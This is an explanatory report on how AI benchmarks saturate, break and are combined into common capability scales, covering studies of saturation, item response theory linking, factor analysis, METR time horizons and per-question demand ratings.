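GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam are less general than their category suggests. GPQA Diamond covers only chemistry (47%), physics (43%) and biology (10%), and 41% of Humanity's Last Exam is mathematics. GPQA Diamond was created to provide hard questions for experiments on how people can supervise AI systems whose answers they cannot easily check. Developers have mostly used it as a general measure of intelligence, and it became the most popular benchmark among Western developers.

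### How benchmarks wear out

Even a well-designed test can become saturated. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied saturation in 60 text benchmarks. They began with 190 benchmarks from 61 developers' reports, added widely cited ones from the research literature, and kept those with clear scoring and current leaderboards. They then added others, such as tests in several languages, to fill gaps.

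They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the maximum possible score, and stagnated when those scores are indistinguishable but still far from the maximum. The top scores on a stagnated benchmark may differ again when a new kind of model appears.

To put a number on saturation, they compare the best score s₁ with the fifth-best s₅. On a test of n questions, they calculate

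R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index approaches 1 as the gap between the scores shrinks relative to the uncertainty, and Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high. The usual formula for the uncertainty divides by n, the number of questions. They divide by √n instead so that a few very large benchmarks do not dominate the results, which means they treat a test of 400 questions as if it had 20.

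Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86%:

| Questions | Uncertainty based on | Saturation index |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | √n, as in the study | 0.86 |
| 10,000 | √n, as in the study | 0.47 |
| 400 | n, the usual formula | 0.05 |

By this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated. That count depends heavily on the formula. When Akhtar and colleagues replaced √n with n, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band (of five, from very low to very high). Their ranking by saturation changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The index also does not distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling.

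They then looked for features that went with a longer useful life.

| Feature | What they found | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 42.9% of benchmarks under two years old were saturated, and 54.5% of those over five | The simple trend was not statistically significant |
| Number of questions | Larger tests were less saturated | The formula partly guarantees this |
| Questions written by experts | Less saturation than in other tests of similar age | The groups differed in age overall |
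| Hidden answers | No clear difference | Only four of the 60 tests were private |
| Free-form answers instead of multiple choice | No clear difference | These groups were similar in age |
| Several languages | Less saturation at first sight | These tests were 16 months younger on average |
| Citations | No clear link after allowing for age | The sample favours widely used tests |

The result on hidden answers has attracted attention because it contradicts common advice, but four private tests are too few to settle the question. Hiding the answers may still prevent memorisation, even if models keep improving at the task and their scores eventually converge.

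The finding about citations is weak evidence against the idea that popularity itself makes a test less useful. But the study provides little evidence about abandoned tests, because it included only benchmarks with a current leaderboard. A benchmark that developers dropped after six months would probably not have qualified.

### Solved, defective or abandoned

A list of benchmarks in use does not show why others disappeared. Models may have solved a test, someone may have found it defective, or developers may have become interested in something else.

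ARC-AGI, the set of visual puzzles behind the ARC Prize, is nearly solved. Akhtar and colleagues named it as a benchmark that had resisted saturation, but in July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 on the original version. The benchmark can now be retired, because it has settled whether language models can solve such puzzles, whatever people think the puzzles reveal about intelligence.

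SWE-bench Verified, a bug-fixing benchmark, was the seventh most popular in Baack and colleagues' data. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and said that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. According to Akhtar and colleagues' summary, many of the tasks that models often failed had faulty tests that rejected working solutions, and scores increasingly reflected how much of the software projects models had seen during training.

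According to The Decoder's report on the audit, OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 tasks and found faulty tests in at least 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the benchmark. If those tests rejected every solution except the one the project had adopted, a skilled model that did not know the adopted solutions could score at most about 84%, and any higher score would partly reflect familiarity with them. The true limit may be higher, because a faulty test can still accept some correct solutions. But anyone who interpreted small gains near the top as progress in programming now has to reconsider them, and would need the results for each task to do so properly.

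Developers do not always drop a test when someone finds errors in it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that peer-reviewed literature contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the test in announcements came after the report, compared with the roughly half expected if mentions had been spread evenly over the year, so the criticism had no visible effect.

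Keeping the test was partly reasonable. Chemistry, biology and medicine supply about 18% of its questions, so an error rate of 29% in those fields would affect about 5% of all questions. That is tolerable while the best models score 30%, but not once they score 95%, because most of the questions they still miss may be ones that contain errors.

MMLU is harder to classify. It was the most popular benchmark among fully open-source models but only 35th among closed ones. Critics had found wrong answers in it, and its successor, MMLU-Pro, was available, with harder questions and ten answer options instead of four. But MMLU was meant to measure what models had learned from their training data, whereas MMLU-Pro was meant to require more reasoning, so a developer that switched was no longer measuring quite the same thing.

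Baack and colleagues found a broader shift of this kind during 2025. Announcements mentioned mathematics, coding and general knowledge less often, and tests of agents more often. All 12 benchmarks of strategic planning in their data came out that year. Developers were selling agents by then, so testing them made sense. Changing tests becomes a harmful fashion when nobody records what the older ones established. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that the creators of a benchmark decide in advance when they will revise or retire it, which would at least make the reason public.

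### Which models academic papers test

Academic papers might provide a steadier record than announcements do. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched a scholarly database for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 18,574 that evaluated language models on applied tasks, mostly in medicine, law, education, coding and science. An AI model read the papers, and the two researchers checked a sample by hand. They compared the strongest model in each paper with the strongest available at the time of the test. They measured strength on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a value of 150.

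The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, about a third more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later Claude Opus 4.5 on the same scale. The lag grew by about four points a year. In early 2026 the most common main model was still GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024.

The size of the lag is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could analyse gave a test date. For the rest, they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication.

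| Assumption about the test date | Median lag in index points |
|---|---|
| On the day of publication | 14.84 |
| 180 days before publication | 10.45 |
| 365 days before publication | 3.83 |
| Only papers that state the date | 3.52 |

The papers that state a date may be unusual. About 28% of papers in medicine did so, but only 5% in coding. In all the estimates, the typical paper tested a model behind the frontier, but the size of the gap varies.

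A careful finding about an older model such as GPT-4 still holds for that model, and later researchers could build on it if they knew the exact version and settings, but they rarely do. Only 36 of 3,052 papers reported every setting that applied to their main model, such as the prompts, the tools and whether the model could reason before answering. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI or language models in general.

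These omissions hinder cumulative knowledge more than the lag does. Suppose one paper reports that "language models" fail at diagnosis and another, two years later, reports that they succeed. If neither paper names its model and settings, readers can't investigate whether the model, the tools or the cases made the difference. Gringras and Salahshoor also checked whether papers with negative conclusions tended to test weaker models than papers with positive ones, and found no clear difference.

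### Why researchers use rankings they distrust

People may also follow a leaderboard without believing it. For *The Trust Paradox*, researchers at the University of Waterloo interviewed eight computer scientists (five doctoral students, one master's student and two postdoctoral researchers) for 30 to 45 minutes each. One researcher conducted and analysed all the interviews, then sent each participant a summary to correct.

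Only three of the study's eight participants described using a leaderboard to narrow down a list of models. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, and one said they had never checked a ranking. These counts support a weaker claim than the study's conclusion that all eight distrusted leaderboards but still used them as a rough guide.

Colleagues mattered more, as seven participants chose models mainly on other people's recommendations. One estimated that recommendations accounted for 90% of his or her use. Some waited until others had adopted a new model, and they tended to keep one that worked for later projects. A model's reputation could spread this way without anyone consulting new evidence. But seven also relied heavily on trying models out, so a recommendation may be based on a researcher's own experience with the model.

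Publishing gave some participants another reason to follow rankings. All three in natural language processing said that reviewers expected comparisons with the top models, and one said that reviewers had asked why a paper did not use larger models, which academic budgets could not cover. The participants in human-computer interaction, and in systems and privacy, felt no such pressure. The sample of eight people, recruited largely through one university, cannot establish how common any of this is, but their answers do show that heavy use of a ranking is poor evidence that its users trust it.

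### Records that disappear

Later researchers can correct an old result only if somebody has kept it. Papers With Code, which hosted over half the leaderboards in Zhao and colleagues' survey, closed in July 2025. Hugging Face has also closed its Open LLM Leaderboard. *The Trust Paradox* cites the Internet Archive's March 2026 copy of that leaderboard's page.

A saved leaderboard page lets readers look up a score, but not check how the evaluator obtained it. Readers also can't use a table of averages to correct a marking error like the one in Hugging Face's mathematics test. These limits matter more for models their developers have withdrawn, because nobody can test them again.

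Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes a partial replacement. The company now marks some datasets as official benchmarks, and anyone can download a ranked list of scores for each one with a few lines of code. This makes results easier to collect than when researchers had to copy them from papers. However, the documentation's example, SWE-bench Verified, has known defects, and a useful record also needs to note these.

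Developers are also disclosing less. Gringras and Salahshoor, citing the 2026 AI Index (an annual report on the field), write that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40 over its last two editions.

### A simulated market for scores

Records of use cannot show how the same developers would have behaved with different benchmarks. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, October 2026) explores this by simulating six developers, an evaluator, 51 groups of consumers, a regulator, the media and four kinds of funders over 40 monthly rounds. Language models make the decisions for the developers, funders and regulator in some runs, and fixed rules do so in others.

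Each simulated model has six capabilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and working as an agent. A benchmark score is a weighted average of these plus random error, and developers publish only their best score so far. Consumers weigh the same capabilities according to their own needs. The researchers deliberately gave reasoning and coding more weight in the benchmarks than consumers give them. In each round, developers learn from their scores what the benchmarks reward and invest accordingly.

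Dave and colleagues then compared public benchmarks with private ones by measuring the gap between a model's score and the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs best matched the benchmark. In the runs with language models, moving to private tests shrank this gap on 10 of 13 benchmarks but widened it on those for instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

The gap could widen because the private questions gave slightly different weights to the capabilities. Suppose a model scores 0.8 for reasoning and 0.5 for knowledge, and clinical users care mainly about knowledge. These invented numbers show the effect:

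| Version of the clinical test | Weight on knowledge | Weight on reasoning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.605 |
| Private | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.650 |

The model scores higher on the private version, although neither the model nor its usefulness to clinicians has changed. When Dave and colleagues kept the tests private but did not change the weights, the consistent pattern disappeared.

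Most of this result follows from the assumptions. Dave and colleagues chose the weights, the consumers' needs and the direction in which private tests differ from public ones, and they had no real market to compare with the simulation. When the simulation started with a different set of benchmarks, the clinical and legal tests did not widen the gap in any run with fixed rules. They therefore present their findings as hypotheses.

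In the simulation, predictions based on the developers' starting capabilities would have gotten the direction of change wrong for three of the 13 benchmarks. Correct predictions required knowing which capabilities the developers had built up in pursuit of scores. The announcements and surveys could not have supplied this finding. If real companies behave similarly, a popular benchmark changes the models it measures. High scores in reasoning and coding could then reflect real skill but be a poor guide to how well models serve people who need something else. Evaluators could test this on existing benchmarks by comparing which capabilities raise scores on the public and private questions, and checking whether the private scores better predict users' satisfaction.

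## Statistical studies that put many benchmarks on one scale

Benchmarks saturate so quickly that a model from 2023 and a model from 2026 may have no test in common. Exam boards have the same problem with pupils who sit different papers. They solve it by linking, which uses shared test-takers or questions to place scores from different tests on one scale. Several groups now do this for AI benchmarks.

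### How two tests come to share a scale

Most linking relies on item response theory. In the version used for benchmarks, a model's expected score depends on its ability C minus the benchmark's difficulty D:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. The slope α measures how sharply scores rise around that point. Arena's rating formula has the same shape, with a second model in place of the benchmark.

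Suppose that two tests both have a slope of 1 and that the older one has a difficulty of 0.

1. Model A scores 88% on the old test. Since 1 / (1 + e^−2) is 0.88, its ability is 2.
2. Model A scores 50% on the new test, so the new test's difficulty is also 2.
3. Model B comes out a year later and scores 88% on the new test. Its ability is 2 above the difficulty, which makes it 4.

Model B never took the old test, but the formula predicts that it would score 98% there.

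The later part of the scale depends entirely on model A. Suppose A's developer had trained it on the old test's questions, and that A would otherwise have scored 73%, which corresponds to an ability of 1. Then the new test's true difficulty is 1, and B's true ability is 3. The scale places every model known only from the new test one unit too high. Their order and the gaps between them are still right, so the mistake can't be found by comparing recent models with one another. It appears only in the long-run trend. An older model that scored 50% on the old test without having trained on its questions has an ability of 0, so the chart shows four units of progress from that model to B when there were three.

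Linking two tests through more shared models reduces random error. If each model's ability is uncertain by 0.5, a link through 25 models is uncertain by only 0.1. Adding models does not help if most of the developers trained on the old test, because the errors are then in the same direction and do not average out.

The estimate of B's ability also depends on the new test's slope. Model A's 50% fixes the test's difficulty whatever the slope, but B's 88% means an ability of 4 only if the slope is 1. With a slope of 2, B's ability would be 3, and with a slope of 0.5 it would be 6. To estimate the slope, researchers need shared models with a wide range of scores, which a very hard new test does not have yet.

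### From 38 benchmarks to one number

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible scores. The team came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which paid for the work. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, which do little to connect the tests. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own runs, with consistent settings. Others came from outside sources that often ran different models through different harnesses, so the ability estimates may partly reflect differences in harness.

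The software adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty would leave every prediction unchanged, so Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, o1-mini 2.16 and GPT-5 2.65. Although the fit used no release dates, the ability of the best models rose in roughly a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67).

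The ranking matched users' impressions, but almost any sensible method would place GPT-5 above GPT-4. A more demanding check compared predicted scores with actual ones. The predictions accounted for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Since the fit had already used these scores, the percentages measure how well one number per model summarises the table, not how well it predicts new results.

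Claude models did better than predicted on the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the companies specialise. They accept that one number cannot fully describe a model, but used one to see whether the simplest version would work.

The scale is least certain for the hardest benchmarks. If the slope is 1, a model whose ability is five units below a benchmark's difficulty should score 0.7%, and a model four units below should score 1.8%. On a test of 50 questions, both should solve fewer than one question on average, so their scores can hardly be used to tell the models apart or estimate the test's difficulty. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

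Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index uses the method with rescaled numbers and continuously updated data. In its published tables, GPT-4 scores 125.8, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, scores 167. A model's score can change between editions even though the model has not changed. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in one table and 142.7 in a later one.

A revision of 0.4 points is small compared with the 17 points between GPT-5 and Astra, but it could change which of two close rivals counts as having led. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on the index changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and that the median model led for about seven weeks. Revisions can therefore change the record of who led more easily than they change the overall trend, so anyone who quotes a value should say which edition of the index it comes from.

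### An index whose units change

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test scores, so the meaning of a score changes whenever the tests change. In January 2026, version 4.0 replaced three older tests, and the top score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*, even though no model had become worse. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three tests, removed another and gave more weight to work by agents. Version 5 followed in October.

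Even gaps between models are not comparable across versions. Under version 4.3, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader. Under version 5, the gap was 12 points, counting Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight although Moonshot had not yet released its weights. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) attributes the wider gap to the switch to private questions, which removed points that developers had gained by optimising for public ones.

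That may be part of it, but version 5 also spreads scores further apart in general. The gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5's lowest and highest effort settings grew from 20 points to 29, and GPT-6.1 Sol's grew from 10 to 20, although each comparison involves only one model. The same stretching would turn a 3-point gap into a 4- to 6-point gap. Something else must explain the rest, and it need not be contamination. One of the widest gaps is on HLE-Diamond, a refined version of an exam that was already public, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 37% and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 68%.

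The choice of questions can widen the gap between two models' scores. Artificial Analysis started with 70 questions for its physics test, CritPt, and dropped the 30 that seven frontier models had solved on all five attempts. Opus 5.5 scores 61% on the remaining 40 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 45%, a gap of 16 points. If both can solve the 30 dropped questions, the gap on all 70 would be 9 points. The shorter test separates leading models better, but its gaps cannot be compared with those on the longer one.

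The index can still be a useful guide to the models on sale in a given month. Artificial Analysis now offers a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time. IT之家 reports that the new index covers the main language models released since November 2022 and draws on Epoch AI's method.

The company also keeps its main index from drifting when new results change the Elo ratings from AA-Briefcase, a test of office work. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes that the index uses a frozen copy of these ratings, so the figure on the test's own page can differ from the one in the index.

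### Auditing the tests that hold a scale together

The reliability of a continuous scale depends on how well its tests link its early and late parts. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) audits those linking tests. The study estimates how fast the price of AI fell between January 2025 and July 2026, holding quality constant. It measures quality on a capability scale that Zhu built from 4,605 scores covering 782 models and 64 benchmarks.

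Ten of the benchmarks serve as anchors. Each needed at least ten scores from models released before 1 July 2024 and at least ten from models released after it, and still had to distinguish the later models from one another. Zhu fitted the anchors first, then held their difficulties and slopes fixed while estimating everything else. A defect in an anchor therefore affects the whole scale, but the links are explicit enough to test.

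If developers have trained on a benchmark's questions, their models should score higher on it than their results on other benchmarks predict. Zhu planned to compare models released before and after each anchor's publication, but could not do this for seven of the ten anchors because nearly every model in the data came later. A second test compared models by year of release, and six of the nine anchors it could cover behaved differently for different years. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so could other changes in how developers build models. The anchors also depend heavily on scores reported by the developers themselves, who supplied 40% of the anchor scores and only 19% of the rest.

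Zhu then rebuilt the scale without the six suspect anchors. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the two versions. The estimated fall in prices changed a great deal. These are the yearly rates under three ways of handling uncertainty in the models' abilities:

| Method | All ten anchors | Without the six suspect anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing many plausible abilities for each model (the planned method) | 40% | 29% |
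| Shrinking uncertain abilities towards the average for their period | 53% | 30% |
| Treating the estimated abilities as exact | 59% | 32% |

Under the planned method, the difference between the columns could be due to chance. Under the other two it is too large for that.

The calculation first estimates how much more a capable model costs than a weaker one at the same moment, then applies that premium to the rise in average ability. When Zhu treated abilities as exact, a model one standard deviation more capable typically cost about 2.7 times as much with all the anchors and about 1.6 times as much without the suspect ones. Average ability rose by about 1.5 standard deviations in both cases. Removing the suspect anchors changed the distances between models but left their order almost intact.

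Zhu concludes that agreement on rankings "does not license claims about levels or increments". Stable rankings in repeated experiments are therefore limited evidence for a chart of AI progress, which shows how far apart models are. The same limit applies to agreement between scales. Zhu's scale has a rank correlation of 0.930 with the Epoch Capabilities Index across 504 models, which supports the order of the models on both scales but is little evidence that either spaces them correctly.

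The audit cannot show that the anchors it passed are clean. For five benchmarks with records of individual questions, Zhu also checked the scale against abilities estimated from those records alone. The median rank correlation was 0.728, but for chess puzzles it was 0.098, so a model's overall ability barely predicts how well it solves them.

The study also had a problem measuring prices. Its first version reported a faster fall, but that calculation included August 2026, the only month in which prices came from live web pages instead of archived ones. Most of the listings changed with the source, but the median price of the 203 models priced in both July and August stayed the same. The November revision ends the calculation in July. Zhu could find the error because the data recorded each price's source.

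### What the common factor might be

Every scale of this kind assumes that one number can represent a model's ability. Researchers test that assumption with factor analysis, a method for finding unobserved variables that would explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. Suppose three tests correlate with one another at 0.64. A single factor that correlates at 0.8 with each test would produce this pattern, because 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. That factor would account for 64% of the variation in each test's scores, and the other 36% would come from skills specific to that test and from error.

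In *AI Cartography* (2026), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues applied factor analysis to more than 4,000 models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which used six benchmarks. They repeatedly sampled questions, fitted six possible structures to the models' answers, and used each structure to predict held-out answers. In the table, lower misfit is better. The prediction score is the chance that a correct answer received a higher predicted probability of being correct than an incorrect one did, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

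| Structure | Misfit | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|
| One factor for each benchmark, all unrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor and nothing else | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| One factor for each benchmark, all driven by a general factor | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| One factor for each benchmark, free to correlate | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general factor plus an unrelated factor for each benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general factor plus correlated factors for each benchmark | 0.04 | 0.77 |

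A single factor predicted held-back answers surprisingly well. Adding a separate factor for each benchmark improved the predictions, and Hardy and colleagues adopted that structure. The most flexible structure fit the sample best but predicted held-back answers poorly, which suggests that it had fitted chance patterns in the sample.

Under every structure, some questions were still more correlated with each other than the factors could explain. Near-duplicate questions would cause this. A benchmark with many of them contains less independent evidence than its length suggests, and its margins of error are too narrow.

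The general factor could be a general ability, similar to the one psychologists infer from people's test results. It could instead reflect the models' size and the effort spent training them. Or it could reflect preparation, if some developers train their models for every kind of benchmark and others do not.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that statistical models of benchmark scores should account for model size. Psychologists' factor models don't include size, because people have no parameter count. When researchers apply them to language models, the dominant factor follows the number of parameters, which developers of open models already publish. Computer scientists make the opposite mistake when they predict scores from size or a few summary variables and ignore measurement error.

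Kearns's Oxford thesis, which became public in February 2026, combines the two approaches. In its statistical model, a language model's size influences a set of capabilities, and those capabilities influence the scores, with some error. When Kearns fitted this to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, the dominant factor disappeared, and the fit improved on measures that penalise complexity. The estimated capabilities also predicted results on benchmarks left out of the fit better than the computer scientists' method did.

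Hardy and colleagues keep the general factor but find that it depends closely on model size, which was linked to about 40% of the variation in scores. Size's relation to the general factor was much steadier across different groups of models than its relation to ordinary scores (0.97 against 0.53, where 1 means perfectly steady). Increasing size did not help everywhere, and gains on one benchmark sometimes came with losses on another.

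Ability and size can both explain the factor, because a larger model may be more able as a result of its size. It is more useful to check whether the factor still separates models of the same size. Suppose size correlates at 0.8 with each of three tests. If the tests share nothing else, their scores will be unrelated among models of the same size, so any remaining agreement means that something besides size connects them. The better predictions in Kearns's study suggest that there is such a connection, but outsiders cannot repeat the analysis on the leading closed models because most of their sizes are secret.

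Preparation seems to explain less. Hardy and colleagues attribute about 9% of the variation that affects rankings to who contributed a model, more than to its architecture or the way it was adapted for use. That figure also reflects other differences between contributors, such as how well they documented their models. The experiment that gave open models equal practice is better evidence. Equal practice strengthened the agreement between benchmarks, whereas it should have weakened it if uneven preparation were the main reason that benchmarks agree.

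These findings come from open models, and many of the 4,000 entries are adapted or merged versions of a few originals, so they are far from 4,000 independent cases. Still, the findings give users of the Epoch Capabilities Index good reason to take a high value as a sign that a model is large and well trained before taking it as a sign of intelligence. The same caution applies to safety scores that rise with capability.

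### Combining rankings when tests disagree

Some leaderboards avoid a common scale by averaging each model's place across the tests. The order of two models can then depend on a third. Suppose that A beats B on three tests and B beats A on two. Model C then joins the list:

| | Tests 1 to 3 | Tests 4 and 5 | Average place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before C joins | A, B | B, A | A 1.4, B 1.6 |
| After C joins | A, B, C | B, C, A | B 1.6, A 1.8, C 2.6 |

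B now ranks ahead of A, although neither has a new result and C lost to B on every test. C changes the order only by pushing A down to third place on two of the tests.

No method of combining rankings is free of such problems. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more candidates, no rule can have all of these features:

- it works for any set of rankings,
- it places A above B whenever every test does,
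- it decides between A and B only by how the tests rank those two, and
- it never lets a single test decide everything.

Averaging scores instead of places avoids the reversal in the table, but it requires a choice of units. If one test's scores run from 20% to 90% and another's from 70% to 75%, the first will largely determine the average. An operator can rescale each test so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 100, but then adding a new worst model changes the other models' scores. Deciding which tests should count more is a judgement about what matters, so it can't be settled by collecting more data.

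Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt used Arrow's result in 2024 to examine benchmarks that combine many tasks. They found a trade-off between diversity and stability: the more the tasks in a benchmark disagreed about the models, the more its overall ranking shifted after irrelevant changes such as adding weak models. Disagreement between tests also caused the reversal in the example above. If A had beaten B on all five tests, adding a third model could not have reversed their order. But five tests that always agree provide little more information than one. An operator who wants a broad leaderboard has to accept a less stable order or publish the separate rankings.

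### A scale measured in working time

Nobody can infer from a value of 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index what GPT-5 is able to do. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, has tied its scale to an outside unit, the time that skilled people need for a task. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR estimates it in four steps:

1. Software engineers attempt 228 tasks while somebody times them, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks there was no valid measurement, and METR used an expert's figure.
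2. Each AI model attempts the tasks several times.
3. For each model, METR fits a curve in which the chance of success p falls as the human time t rises: log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t).
4. The horizon is the time at which p is 50%, which is 2 to the power a/b.

If time is measured in minutes, a model with a = 4.2 and b = 0.6 has a horizon of 2⁷, or 128 minutes. It should complete 78% of tasks that take people half an hour and 23% of those that take eight and a half hours. The model is therefore not dependable on all tasks shorter than its horizon.

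By METR's estimates, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes and GPT-5 one of about 3 hours, as Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, recounts. Ho and colleagues found that their own scale converts fairly well into these times. They fitted a formula to about 60% of the models that both projects had measured:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The formula gives a horizon of just under 4 minutes for GPT-4, which has an ability of 1.60, and about 3 hours for GPT-5, which has an ability of 2.65. On the remaining models, it accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Single benchmarks usually accounted for less, with a median of 62% among the 18 with enough data. The agreement is encouraging because METR's tasks are separate from most of the 38 benchmarks. But newer models do better on both scales, and any two measures that rise steadily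 over time will correlate.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 26 models. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the shape of that relation from the data instead, and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI.

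A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier to achieve than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart. Equal distances on the scale still don't represent equally difficult gains, even though measuring in time seems to solve this spacing problem.

Their curves predicted results on held-back groups of tasks better than METR's approach did on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement came from models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual models the difference was within the margin of error. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

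Besides horizons, Nguyen and Fithian's analysis gives each model an ability score that isn't expressed in an outside unit such as minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published figures almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on software tasks, even if its labels in minutes are wrong for part of its range.

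Hours of human time may not work as a unit for other kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that human time was only weakly related to AI success in understanding videos, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of jobs. In those fields, a horizon in hours would seem more precise than the tasks justify.

For the best models, the main difficulty is a shortage of hard tasks. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, which left few that could set an upper limit on the estimate. The ends of that interval are almost four doublings apart. Ho and colleagues' formula implies a doubling about every four months, so the uncertainty about this one model covers more than a year of progress. Lee quotes METR's David Rein, who called the measurement "extremely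 noisy."

METR has since warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In June 2026 it published three incompatible values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and said that the figures were not robust. Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to build and time, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising with the time a task takes humans. If difficulty levels off again beyond 30 hours, a model could move through that range quickly and appear to have made a great leap.

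## Studies of whether scores predict performance on other tasks

The scales in the previous section mostly summarise results that researchers already had. Predicting new results is a stricter test of transfer, because researchers cannot fit the scale to results they have not yet seen. To add information, a benchmark score must also predict those results better than a simple baseline, such as the model's size.

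People use scores to predict how well a model will do on new questions of the same kind, on a different test of the same property, and on useful work outside any test. A score that predicts one of these may not predict the others.

### Rating what each question demands

An average score is a poor guide to single questions. DeepSeek-R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on AIME, a mathematics competition, but that figure gives the same forecast for the easiest problem as for the hardest. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to do better by describing the questions as well as the models. Their method has four steps:

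1. A language model rates each question on 18 scales, following written rubrics. Zero means that the question makes no demand of that kind, and the top level is "5 or above". The team checked these ratings against people's.
2. The model under study answers all 16,108 questions, which come from 20 benchmarks.
3. For each scale, the researchers find the level at which the model succeeds half the time, leaving out questions that demand more than that level on any other scale. This level is the model's ability.
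4. A statistical program learns from the ratings and the model's record of successes and failures, and then forecasts its chance of success on new questions.

Eleven of the scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. For example, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The other two scales measure how unusual a question is and how much work it takes. Work is rated separately because ten easy sums are harder to get right than one but need no more mathematical skill. The forecasts also use a nineteenth number, which measures how hard the answer is to guess.

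Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2, a gap that an average score would not show.

Zhou and colleagues tested the forecasts on 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. They compared the forecasts with two methods that work directly from a question's text. One uses numbers that summarise the question's words, and the other is a Llama model trained to predict success. The table uses the same kind of prediction score as the factor analysis in the previous section, averaged over the models with more weight on the more accurate ones.

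| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word summaries | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks the program had learned from | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| From new tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

Guessing gives 0.5, and so does a model's average score, because it is the same for every question. On familiar tasks, the ratings did no better than the trained Llama, but they needed only four seconds of training per model instead of 300 hours. They outperformed it on new benchmarks, where the word summaries did slightly worse than guessing. The ratings' forecasts there were also closer to actual success rates, differing by an average of about 4 percentage points, compared with 12 for the trained Llama.

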